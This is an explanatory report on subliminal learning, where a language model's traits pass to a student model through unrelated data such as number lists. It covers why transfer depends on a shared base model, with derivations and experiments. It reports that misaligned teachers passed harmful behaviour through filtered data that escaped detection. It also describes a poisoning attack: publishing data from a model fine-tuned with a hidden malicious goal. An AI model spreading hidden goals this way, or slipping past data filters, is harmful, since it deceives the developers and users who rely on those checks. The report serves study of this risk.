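# Why subliminal trait transfer depends on a shared base model

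## What subliminal learning is and what it means to share a base model

Subliminal learning occurs when one AI model passes a behavioural trait to another through training data unrelated to that trait. In the best-known example, researchers give a language model (the teacher) a preference for owls, have it produce lists of numbers, and train a second model (the student) on those lists. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "owl" far more often than it otherwise would. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

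Cloud and colleagues saw subliminal learning mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model. In this report, a base model is the trained model that researchers turn into a teacher or student by further training or by prompting. Many papers use the term only for models that haven't been trained as chat assistants, but here it also covers a finished chat model if teachers and students start from it. The dependence on a shared base model would be odd if the numbers contained a message about owls in any ordinary sense, because a different model should be able to pick up such a message too.

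### Training, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Its input is text cut into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or digits. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, for how well that token would come next. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

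p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. To generate text, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Some models have a single token for "713", while others split it into several. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' stated favourite animals by choosing which random numbers to train on, and the method worked best in models that use a single token for such numbers.

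Training adjusts a model's weights θ by gradient descent. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the training text, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. Each step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. The gradient depends on the current weights, so two models with different weights will generally change in different ways when they train on the same text. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses an enormous amount of text, while fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and uses a much smaller dataset.

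Most subliminal-learning experiments on openly available models fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so that the model computes with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here the rank r sets how small B and A are, and α sets the strength of the addition. Only B and A change during training. B starts at zero, so before the first step the student gives exactly the same outputs as its base model. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights for GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

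Distillation is training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to transfer what a large model, or a group of models, had learned to a small one. They trained the small model on the large model's probabilities for every possible answer, because the probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information. For example, an image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still a far higher one than it gives "carrot".

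Language models can be distilled in two ways, and the difference affects what "unrelated data" means. In hard-label distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated, and the only target at each position is the token the teacher produced. In soft-label distillation, the target is the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran both in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In their soft-label version, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities. They screened out text that mentioned the trait animal, such as a bear, but the targets still included the teacher's probability for the token "bear" at every position. A soft-label student therefore gets some direct information about the trait. The effect is hardest to explain when the student trains on number lists, because they give it no such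 information.

### The number-sequence experiment

Researchers usually make a teacher in one of two ways. The simpler way is to use a system prompt, an instruction placed before every exchange, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The other way is to fine-tune the teacher until it has the trait, as with the owl teacher in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

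The teacher then continues number sequences. In a typical prompt, from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), it is given 378, 232, 489, 550 and asked for more random three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything other than a list of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) kept only lists of positive integers below 1,000 with one consistent separator. Blank and colleagues added a second filter, a language model told to flag any numbers that might hint at cats, such as 9, for the nine lives, or the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in the standard computer code for letters.

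The student begins as a fresh copy of the base model, without the system prompt, and trains on the examples that pass the filter, usually ten thousand of them. This is not much training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which uses batches of 66, one pass through such a dataset takes about 150 steps. The researchers then ask the student about fifty questions, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", and count how often it answers with the teacher's animal. Tang and colleagues worked with models that have no chat training and cannot answer questions, so they gave the student unfinished sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" and measured the probability of the animal's name as the next token.

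Experiments compare the student with a control student, trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The control is needed because a model may name owls now and then anyway, and fine-tuning on any list of numbers may shift its answers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the press release for the *Nature* study, reports that in tests with GPT-4.1, students of a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students. The effect also appeared when the teacher's output was code, and it extended to harmful traits. Students of a misaligned teacher, one that gave malicious-seeming answers, produced harmful answers themselves, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

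Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the possibility in Scientific American that the filters missed something. Cloud replied there that even the model that generated the numbers cannot match them to the right trait better than chance. This is decent evidence against a hidden reference that a reader could find, though its strength depends on how good models are at inspecting such lists. The dependence on a shared base model is stronger evidence, because a legible hint about owls should work on any competent model.

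Nief and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service but much less consistent ones in open models, which they fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 8. OpenAI does not disclose how its service changes a model's weights, so outsiders cannot inspect the system that shows the effect most clearly. Nearly all the work on mechanism uses models in which the effect is less reliable.

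### Four meanings of "the same model"

When a GPT-4.1 teacher produces data for a GPT-4.1 student, the two have everything in common up to the point where the trait comes in. The experiment cannot show which part of that common ground does the work. "The same model" might mean any of these:

- The same random weights before pretraining. A seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, fixes them, so two training runs with the same seed and the same code can begin identically.
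- The same pretrained checkpoint, that is, the same saved weights after pretraining. This is what sharing a base model amounts to.
- The same architecture: the same number, size and arrangement of layers, whatever the values of the weights.
- Similar behaviour, with weights that may be entirely different.

Two models that share a checkpoint also share the other three, but models can share some of the four without sharing them all. The Pythia family of small open models includes an example. Pythia-160M has about 160 million weights, and its makers trained it on the Pile, a large collection of English text. They trained another model, Pythia-160M-data-seed1, with the same architecture and random starting weights, on the same text in a different order. After 143,000 training steps the two models have different weights, so they share an architecture and a random start but not a checkpoint.

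Another sister, Pythia-160M-seed1, differs from the original in both its random starting weights and the order of its training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine such sisters for each of five model sizes. With two exceptions among the largest models, sisters of the same size had similar accuracy on standard tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, settled around 0.5. Long and Paulo report, in what they call a preliminary note, that the numbers that best instil an animal preference also vary between sisters trained with the same recipe.

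Even the labels on these models need checking. The family includes "weight-seed" models, which were supposed to share Pythia-160M's data order and differ only in their random starting weights. Tang and colleagues compared the saved files and found that the weights differed from Pythia-160M's at step 0 but matched them exactly at step 1, as if something had reset them. The models then diverged from Pythia-160M again, even though they now shared its weights and data order. This was probably because the optimizer, which computes each weight update, had kept a running average from one gradient taken at the discarded weights. By the end of pretraining, the models were about as far from Pythia-160M as those that had seen the data in a different order. The researchers had to train their own models to get ones that differed only in their random starting weights.

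The literature uses "initialization" in two ways. Cloud and colleagues offer a theorem to explain subliminal learning, which assumes that teacher and student share an initialization and describes what one small training step on the teacher's outputs does to the student. Here the word means the weights at the start of the training being discussed. For a fine-tuned language model, those are the base model's weights; Hu and colleagues likewise describe a model about to undergo fine-tuning as "initialized to pre-trained weights". The small image classifier that accompanies the theorem has no pretraining, so its starting weights are random. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), a later study of that classifier, therefore uses "shared initialization" to mean the same random seed. Studies of pretraining, including those of van der Wal and colleagues and Tang and colleagues,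 instead use "initialization" to mean the random weights before the first step of pretraining.

Pythia-160M and its data-seed1 variant share an initialization in the pretraining sense but not in the theorem's sense, because fine-tuning would start from different weights in each. The theorem therefore does not apply to them. The two senses are easy to confuse. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that "shared initialization is required", partly because networks must start out very similar to develop similar internal structure, which is a point about the random start. But the teacher and student in their experiments were copies of one finished model, so the experiments cannot distinguish a need for a common random start from a need for a common checkpoint.

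If "base model" means the checkpoint, sharing one does not always seem to be enough for a trait to pass. Nief and colleagues got no transfer of a preference for dolphins between copies of one Qwen model at any LoRA rank they tried. Sharing a base model may not be necessary either. In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, available in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), Cloud and colleagues wrote that they did not observe the effect between different base models. However, the 2026 press release uses the weaker "mainly", and Tang and colleagues have since reported exceptions. The theorem covers only students that start from the teacher's own starting weights, so it can help show whether a shared base model is enough, but not whether one is necessary.

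## The finding that traits rarely pass between different base models

Cloud and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass between different models by training students made from one model on number lists from a teacher made from another. Their models included GPT-4.1, its smaller versions GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. With one exception, teachers did not reliably pass on a preference to students made from a different model.

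### The pairs and the results

As in the same-model experiments, Cloud and colleagues counted how often students named the teacher's animal. According to Graphcore's *Subliminal Learning*, the two baselines for GPT-4.1 nano were the model before fine-tuning and a control student. The researchers trained each student three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

A nano student readily picked up the preference of a nano teacher. Brodsky's IBM article, *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, reports that the effect disappeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 on the same data. Transfer from Qwen2.5 to nano also failed, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. Fox News reports that traits did pass from Qwen to Qwen.

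| Teacher and student | What they have in common | Did the preference pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Both GPT-4.1 nano | The whole base model | Yes |
| Both Qwen2.5 | The whole base model | Yes |
| An OpenAI model and Qwen2.5 | Neither the maker nor the weights | No, in either direction |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | The maker and probably the pretrained weights | Yes, in both directions |
| Other mixed pairs of OpenAI models | The maker | Not reliably |

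Shared starting weights explain the results better than a shared developer or architecture does. Press coverage often got this wrong. Live Science and Fox News divided the models by company, reporting that OpenAI's models could influence one another but not Alibaba's. If that were right, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 should have passed traits to each other as easily as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did. Brodsky attributes transfer to "the same underlying architecture", but also reports that closely related models from different checkpoints did not always pass on a trait.

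### Why GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are an exception

When Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4o on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher, its preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose, and the same happened with the roles reversed. Their explanation came from a podcast interview in which Michelle Pokrass, who led post-training research for GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, described how the company made these models. According to TubeGraph's summary of the interview, the standard GPT-4.1 received a "mid-train", meaning that OpenAI further trained an existing pretrained model on newer material, while mini and nano were "new pre-trains". Pokrass apparently did not name the existing model, but GPT-4o's is the obvious candidate.

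If GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share an ancestor, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano each began from new random weights, the exception supports the claim. The preference passed between the two models with shared ancestry, even though the names suggest that GPT-4.1 is closer to mini and nano. This also counts against some rival explanations. All four models came from one company, which probably trained them on similar text and gave them similar chat training. If similar training were enough, more of the mixed pairs should have worked.

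GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably share both weights and architecture. GPT-4.1 mini and nano are smaller, so they cannot have the same weights as GPT-4.1 or quite the same architecture. One matching pair therefore cannot show whether transfer requires the same weights or just the same size and layout. No one outside OpenAI can inspect the models to confirm their ancestry.

The exception supports the claim but also suggests a less strict version of it. Cloud and colleagues made their teachers and students from the finished versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had trained separately for some time after they diverged from a common ancestor. The two models count here as different base models, so this is a case of cross-model transfer. Apparently a student's starting weights do not have to be identical to the teacher's, and descent from the same checkpoint can be enough.

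### From "not observed" to "mainly"

The researchers have described the result in different ways. The July 2025 preprint reported only that they had not observed the effect between different base models. A summary from the same month, quoted in Schneier's *Subliminal Learning in AIs* (2025), made a stronger claim: "This effect only occurs when the teacher and student share the same base model." Cloud told Brodsky much the same, but referred to models "derived from the same base model". That wording could include GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, if "base model" means the pretrained model behind both.

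The abstract of the *Nature* version, reprinted in the DAIR.AI Academy's *Subliminal Learning*, keeps the word "only" but widens the condition to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". The addition seems to come from a new experiment with the small image classifier, in which a trait passed between networks with different random starting weights once their behaviour matched. The press release that accompanied publication uses "mainly" instead, and refers to cases where teacher and student are the same model. The two wordings are compatible, because if matched models can also pass on traits, then the effect occurs mainly, but not only, within one model.

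The phrase "behaviourally matched" makes the claim harder to test, because any two competent chat models behave alike in many ways and the abstract gives no threshold for a match. If a preference later passes between two unrelated language models, a defender of the claim could reply that the two must have matched. To be testable, the claim needs a measure of similarity that researchers can apply before they train the student.

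Whether traits pass "only" or "mainly" between models with the same base also matters in practice. Cloud told Brodsky that, because of the restriction, "there are only a limited number of settings" in which developers need to worry. A company would be safe from this effect when training its model on another company's outputs, but might not be when training a new version on text from an older one. In 2026, Oskar Hollinsworth of the research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, described to Live Science how someone could use the effect deliberately. An attacker could fine-tune a model to have a hidden malicious goal, use it to generate training data that other people would find useful, and publish the data. The goal could then pass to any model fine-tuned on that data from the same base model. If traits sometimes pass between unrelated models as well, the attacker has more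 targets and Cloud's reassurance is weaker.

### What the failures say about the numbers

The failed pairs also suggest that no hints about owls slipped through the filter. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 both learned their associations from large amounts of human writing, so any such hints should have made Qwen2.5 favour owls. Qwen2.5 showed no such preference, so Cloud and colleagues inferred that the lists contain patterns specific to the model that produced them.

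This argument assumes that a different model would respond to any hints left in the data, and some evidence supports that. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews experiments in which teachers wrote ordinary text instead of numbers. Preferences did pass between model families in those experiments, and follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often identify. An unrelated student can therefore learn from meaning that gets past a filter.

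Despite these failures, the numbers could still be a private code that refers to owls for only one model. A commenter on Schneier's post compared the lists to steganography, which hides a message inside something innocent, with the base model as the key. The comparison explains why GPT-4.1 nano can learn from the lists and Qwen2.5 cannot. But it is misleading if it suggests that a model with the right key can read the message, because the numbers had their effect only through training. Even the model that generated the numbers could not match them to the trait, and Live Science reports that in-context learning, in which a model gets the examples in its prompt instead of training on them, did not reveal the trait either.

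Hadley and Gultepe offer a reason why transfer to a different model should fail. They treat the teacher as effectively a random network when it generates numbers. A prompt about tigers shifts the frequencies of the numbers, but the shift depends on accidents of the teacher's weights, so a prompt about lions may not shift them in a similar way, even though the animals are alike. The shift can lead a student back to tigers only if the student's own weights link the two in the same way, and there is no particular reason to expect this of a model that started from different weights.

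### Could the experiments have missed a weak effect?

Transfer can fail for reasons other than a mismatch between the models. Some models may be unable to learn subliminally from any teacher. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in general but found none in one open model, Ministral. If Ministral had been the student in a mixed pair, its failure to acquire the trait would not have been evidence about shared weights. The teacher can also be the cause, since Tang and colleagues found that the ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately during pretraining.

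The same-model results help with this problem. Tang and colleagues compared saved checkpoints from a single model's pretraining and found that transfer between them was close to a product of two factors, one for the teacher's checkpoint and one for the student's, with a correction for how near the checkpoints were. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that different models followed the same rule without the correction. Write t for how well a model transmits and s for how well it acquires, with G for GPT-4.1 nano and Q for Qwen2.5. The two same-model results multiply to the same number as the two mixed ones:

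(t_G s_G) × (t_Q s_Q) = (t_G s_Q) × (t_Q s_G)

If both models can teach copies of themselves, the left side is clearly above zero, so the mixed pairs cannot both be near zero. But both were near zero, or at least too weak to detect. This is good evidence that transfer failed because of the pairing and not because of either model alone. The evidence would be better if same-model transfer in Qwen2.5 were stronger, but the effect is less consistent in open models than in OpenAI's. Besides having different weights, GPT and Qwen models split numbers into tokens differently, which could hide a signal that depends on particular three-digit numbers.

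A study with few training runs may also lack the statistical power to detect transfer. If a preference passed between two models in only one run out of five, three runs would miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and five runs about a third of the time. Even if one run showed it, the average might still look much like the control. Because an average can hide an effect confined to the strongest runs, Tang and colleagues trained tens of thousands of small students and counted those with a stronger preference than every control student. They detected transfer between different base models this way.

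The usual test, which counts one-word answers, can also miss a transferred trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* describes students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in short stories and other everyday answers. The same study found that identical number lists could produce a strong preference or almost none, depending on how the researchers restricted changes to the student's weights. A mixed pair that doesn't pass on a trait under one training method might therefore do so under another.

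These points make it unsafe to conclude that traits never pass between different base models, but they weaken the inference about meaning much less. If ordinary hints explained why students of a GPT-4.1 teacher named its favourite over 60% of the time, an unrelated student should have shown an effect of roughly that size, and three runs would have been more than enough to detect it. Weak, occasional transfer cannot explain the strong effect within one model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* later found transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

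### A test with letter counting

All these experiments used preferences, which a stray hint might in principle convey. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the ability to count how often a given letter occurs in a string of 11 to 13 English words. A hint in unrelated text can hardly teach a model to count letters. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the *Nature* study, so this new test was not entirely independent of it.

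The researchers made the teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model from Alibaba, on 39,600 solved examples. It then counted correctly 97.6% of the time. They had the teacher answer everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and discarded prompts and answers with words related to counting letters or spelling. They trained students on the remaining 11,000 examples, using only the teacher's text, without its probabilities.

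A student made from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the untouched model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. The student reached 59.8% when the researchers limited LoRA in both teacher and student to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

They then trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an Nvidia model of similar size, on answers from the Qwen teacher. It scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before any training. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%. With 3,300 test questions, the random error in each score is about half a percentage point, so the test could easily have missed a one-point gain, but not one as large as the Qwen student's 17 points.

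Dubiński and colleagues attribute this to the same dependence on a shared base model that Cloud and colleagues saw. But Nemotron's weak starting ability could also explain it. The correct answers ran from 0 to 10, each equally often, so a model that always gave the same number would score 9.1%. By that standard, Nemotron began with almost no ability to count letters, while the Qwen student was already right more than a quarter of the time. The researchers describe the Qwen result as the strengthening of an existing ability, which Nemotron mostly lacked.

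In another experiment, they taught a Qwen teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task that an untrained copy could not do at all. A student with the same base model learned the answer format from the teacher's text, but its predictions explained none of the variation in the correct outputs. It made real progress only when it trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities, which raised that figure to 38%. So a student can fail to acquire an ability from text even when it shares the teacher's base model. The Nemotron student's failure with the Qwen teacher would be much better evidence of a mismatch if a Nemotron student improved with a Nemotron teacher, but that comparison is missing.

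The amount of data may also matter. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's number lists. The student first answered such prompts in French only after about 3.4 million examples. The letter-counting dataset had about 11,000, and with that few examples the French transfer would have looked like a failure too.

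## The argument that a shared start pulls the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a student network that starts from the same weights as its teacher. According to *Subliminal Learning*, their July 2025 summary of the work, a single small enough training step on the teacher's outputs "necessarily moves the student toward the teacher, regardless of the training distribution". The theorem gives a reason why number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher can affect a GPT-4.1 nano student. Determining whether it also explains why Qwen2.5 learned nothing from those lists takes some extra algebra.

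### What the theorem covers

The argument starts with two copies of one network, a teacher and a student. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on any loss L. To give the teacher a preference for owls, for example, L might measure how badly it predicts the text "My favourite animal is the owl". The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on inputs that may have nothing to do with L.

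According to the theorem, the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, meaning that their inner product is never negative. To calculate the inner product, we multiply the two steps' changes to each weight and add up the results. It is positive if the steps point in broadly the same direction, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. If it is positive and the steps are small enough, the student's step also reduces L, so the student becomes slightly better at predicting that its favourite animal is the owl, although it trained only on other data.

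Training a student to imitate its teacher on one set of inputs does not guarantee that it will become more like the teacher in other ways. A large network has so many weights that many different changes to them would produce the same outputs on a set of number prompts, and some of those changes would weaken the student's preference for owls. The theorem rules out such changes for one small step from the teacher's starting point.

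In the theorem, the student trains directly on the teacher's outputs, so for language models the proof fits soft-label distillation more closely than training on filtered number lists.

### The derivation for squared error

The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it in this form, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses the same central formula.

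Call the shared starting weights θ₀, and write f(θ, x) for the outputs of a network with weights θ on an input x. The teacher takes a step of size ε down the gradient of its loss, so its weights change by

D = −ε∇L(θ₀)

The effect on its outputs depends on the Jacobian J, a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. Multiplying J by a small change in the weights gives the resulting change in the outputs, to a good approximation. The teacher's outputs on x therefore shift by

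f(θ₀ + D, x) − f(θ₀, x) ≈ JD

The student is still at θ₀, so JD is also the difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its loss is half the squared length of that difference, and the gradient of this loss at θ₀ is −JᵀJD. Here Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. It converts an error in the outputs into a change in the weights. With step size a, the student's weights change by

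S = aJᵀJD

The inner product of the two steps is then

D · S = a(JD) · (JD) = a|JD|²

This is a squared length multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The effect on the teacher's loss follows, because D is the gradient of L multiplied by −ε:

change in L ≈ ∇L(θ₀) · S = −(a/ε)|JD|²

The teacher's loss falls for the student or, to first order, stays where it was.

A training step averages over a batch of inputs, each with its own Jacobian. Each input contributes a term of the form |JD|², which is never negative, so the terms cannot cancel. The result therefore holds for any training distribution. Number prompts, cooking questions and random noise may move the student by very different amounts, but none of them can move it away from the teacher.

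Language models usually train on probabilities instead of squared error, but the inner product has the same sign. If the student minimises the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities, the inner product is the variance of the teacher's logit shifts, with each token weighted by its probability, multiplied by a. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the teacher's step raises only the logit of the most likely one, by 0.1, the variance is 0.1² × 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.002. A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every logit shifts by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

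The sign is fixed because the same Jacobian enters twice. It converts the teacher's change in weights into a change in outputs, and its transpose converts the student's error in outputs back into a change in weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, make the same point by following the student's answers instead of its weights. They consider a network with two sets of outputs, one for a task and one that is never trained in the teacher, both computed from the same hidden layers. If the teacher takes one step on a task example, and the student takes one step to match the teacher's untrained outputs, the student's task outputs for that example change in proportion to

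−MMᵀg

where g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its task outputs. Mᵀ describes how the teacher's step on the task altered its untrained outputs, and M describes how the student's step on those outputs alters its task outputs. The two are transposes of each other only because both networks have the same Jacobian, and a matrix multiplied by its own transpose can never reverse a direction.

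### A worked example with two weights

An example network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0. Its trait output is w₁ and another output is w₁ + w₂, so their Jacobian rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively. The teacher's loss L is half the squared gap between the trait output and 1, so it starts at 0.5.

With ε = 0.1, the teacher's step moves its weights to (0.1, 0). Its trait output rises to 0.1, and so does its other output, although the teacher did not train on it.

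The student trains only on that other output, where its value is 0 and the target is 0.1. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent changes them equally, and a step of size 0.5 moves the student's weights to (0.05, 0.05). This raises its trait output from 0 to 0.05. The inner product of the teacher's and student's steps is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which matches a|JD|² = 0.5 × 0.1². The loss L is 0.451 for the student and 0.405 for the teacher.

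After this step, the student's other output is exactly 0.1, which matches its training target. Further training would change nothing, yet the student has only half of the teacher's trait. Many other pairs of weights would also have matched the target. At (−1, 1.1), for example, the other output is 0.1, but the trait output is −1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) doesn't reach that pair because it moves to the nearest pair that fits. The student's trait comes from the part of the teacher's change that gradient descent reproduces.

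The example also shows why the student's step must be small. The student starts 0.1 from the teacher, and at (0.05, 0.05) it is about 0.07 away. A step of size 1 would have taken it to (0.1, 0.1), which is again 0.1 away, and a larger step would have left it farther away than it started. The inner product is positive for all of these steps, so a step can point toward the teacher and still overshoot.

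### When the pull is zero or too weak to notice

The inner product is zero when JD = 0 for every training input. The teacher's step then leaves the outputs the student trains on unchanged to first order, so the student has no error to correct. In the two-weight network, this would happen if the other output were w₂ alone in both teacher and student. The teacher moves only w₁, so its other output stays at 0, and a student that already outputs 0 does not move.

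Brockers and colleagues argue that an exact zero is essentially impossible when the inputs are random noise. That is reasonable for their small classifier, but it doesn't rule out a positive pull that is far too weak to matter.

Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They made teachers by continuing the training with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. Each student began as a copy of the original network and was trained on pictures of digits alone to match its teacher's digit outputs. The researchers then counted how often the students confused trousers with sandals.

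Every student shared its teacher's starting weights, but how much of the teacher's confusion it picked up depended heavily on the type of network. Students picked up almost none in convolutional networks, a standard design for images. In a fully connected network with four hidden units, the student's rate of confusion was 41% of the teacher's, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. In a simulated quantum network, it was 95%.

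Zhang and Chen also used the Jacobian of the digit outputs to estimate how much of the teacher's relevant weight change was visible through those outputs. The estimates were close to zero for the convolutional networks, 0.11 for the fully connected one and 0.73 for the quantum one. Transfer followed the same order, as the derivation would suggest, but the amounts did not match closely. The fully connected network had 11% visibility and 41% transfer. Each transfer figure also comes from only three to five runs. Visibility therefore seems more useful for ranking networks than for predicting how strongly a trait will pass.

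This argument also helps in thinking about language models. A shared base model ensures that whatever part of the teacher's change is reflected in the training data pushes the student toward the teacher, though a list of numbers may reflect little of that change.

### What changes with a different start

The calculation below is an original extension to students with different starting weights, not part of the published proof.

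Suppose the teacher is made from one base model and the student from another. The student has its own Jacobian, J′, and its outputs differ from the teacher's before anyone adds a trait. Call this initial gap G, the outputs of the teacher's base model minus those of the student's. Once the teacher has moved, the total difference is G + JD, and the student's step is

S = aJ′ᵀG + aJ′ᵀJD

The term aJ′ᵀG moves the student toward the teacher's base model and would be there without any trait. For two unrelated language models it will usually be much the larger term, because their number lists differ in many ways that have nothing to do with owls. A control student, trained on outputs from the teacher's base model, takes the step aJ′ᵀG and nothing else. Subtracting its step leaves the part due to the trait:

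aJ′ᵀJD

This is the theorem's formula when J′ and J are the same, but the sign is no longer fixed when they differ. The two-weight network is an example if the teacher stays as before but the student's other output depends differently on its weights. Both networks start with an output of 0, so there is no initial gap.

| Student's other output | Weights after the step | Trait output | L |
|---|---|---|---|
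| w₁ + w₂, as in the teacher | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.451 |
| w₂ − w₁ | (−0.05, 0.05) | −0.05 | 0.551 |
| w₂ | (0, 0.05) | 0 | 0.500 |

All three students train on the same target, 0.1, and get closer to it, but one acquires some of the trait, one acquires its opposite and one is unaffected.

An initial gap makes the control student essential. Suppose the student's other output is w₂ − w₁ + 0.3, so that it starts at 0.3. Training on the teacher's 0.1 raises the student's trait output to 0.1, while training a control student on the base model's output of 0 raises its trait output to 0.15. The teacher's trait has therefore lowered the student's trait output by 0.05, as in the table, although without the control the rise to 0.1 would look like a successful transfer.

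For real networks, "toward the teacher" is not quite the right test. Two models can store the same knowledge in different weights, and if they have different numbers of weights, it isn't even possible to compare their steps weight by weight. What matters is whether the step makes the student itself more inclined to the trait. Let D′ be the step the student would take if it trained on L directly, starting from its own weights. The trait passes, to first order, if the inner product of D′ with the trait part of the student's step is positive:

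D′ · aJ′ᵀJD = a(J′D′) · (JD)

JD is the change that acquiring the trait made to the teacher's outputs on the training inputs, and J′D′ is the change it would make to the student's. A liking for owls should therefore pass through number lists if it would change the student's choice of numbers in much the same way as it changed the teacher's. When the two models share a start, the changes are identical and their product is |JD|². Otherwise, the changes may agree on some inputs and disagree on others, and the product averaged over many inputs can be close to zero.

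For number lists and unrelated models, the product should usually be small, which fits Hadley and Gultepe's explanation of why such transfer fails. But if the teacher's text contained an ordinary hint, such as more frequent mentions of feathers, the product would be positive for almost any pair of models, because any competent model would probably also mention feathers more often after learning to like owls.

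The formula also helps explain the exception, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. If the student's starting weights are close to the teacher's, then J′ is close to J and D′ is close to D, so the product stays positive until the differences are large enough to outweigh |JD|². Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, describe the theory more loosely, as applying to a student that starts "sufficiently close to the teacher". GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o might be such a pair, but no one has established how close the starting weights must be.

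Some direct evidence suggests that the push disappears with an unrelated start. Li and colleagues tracked it at every step in a small digit classifier and found it close to zero throughout for a student with different random starting weights. That student reached 9.52% accuracy, about what guessing would give, compared with 75.16% for a student with the teacher's starting weights. Brockers and colleagues show that random changes to the student's output layer alone can be enough to remove the guarantee. Without the guarantee, the push may have either sign, so it can still be positive.

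### Sufficient, but for what?

The theorem shows that a shared start is enough to rule out a step away from the teacher, but it does not show that a student needs a shared start to step toward the teacher. When Cloud and colleagues wrote that the theorem "requires" a shared initialization, they meant that the proof assumes one. The proof would still be correct if traits passed easily between every pair of models.

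Readers could still reasonably suspect that shared initialization was necessary, given the theorem and the failed transfers. Tang and colleagues describe that inference, then report language models that passed on preferences despite different starting weights. Their results contradict the inference but not the theorem. Li and colleagues call shared initialization "a strict prerequisite", which their algebra does not establish. They show that the fixed sign depends on it and that transfer failed without it in one small classifier, but neither result rules out transfer between other pairs of models.

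Even as a sufficient condition, the theorem covers only the teacher's loss L, and the trait researchers test is usually only one part of what L measures. Zhang and Chen's teachers, for instance, trained on digits and on many kinds of clothing besides the mislabelled trousers and sandals. A student could reduce that combined loss by getting better at digits while confusing trousers and sandals no more than before. The guarantee applies most directly to a trait when the teacher was trained on little else.

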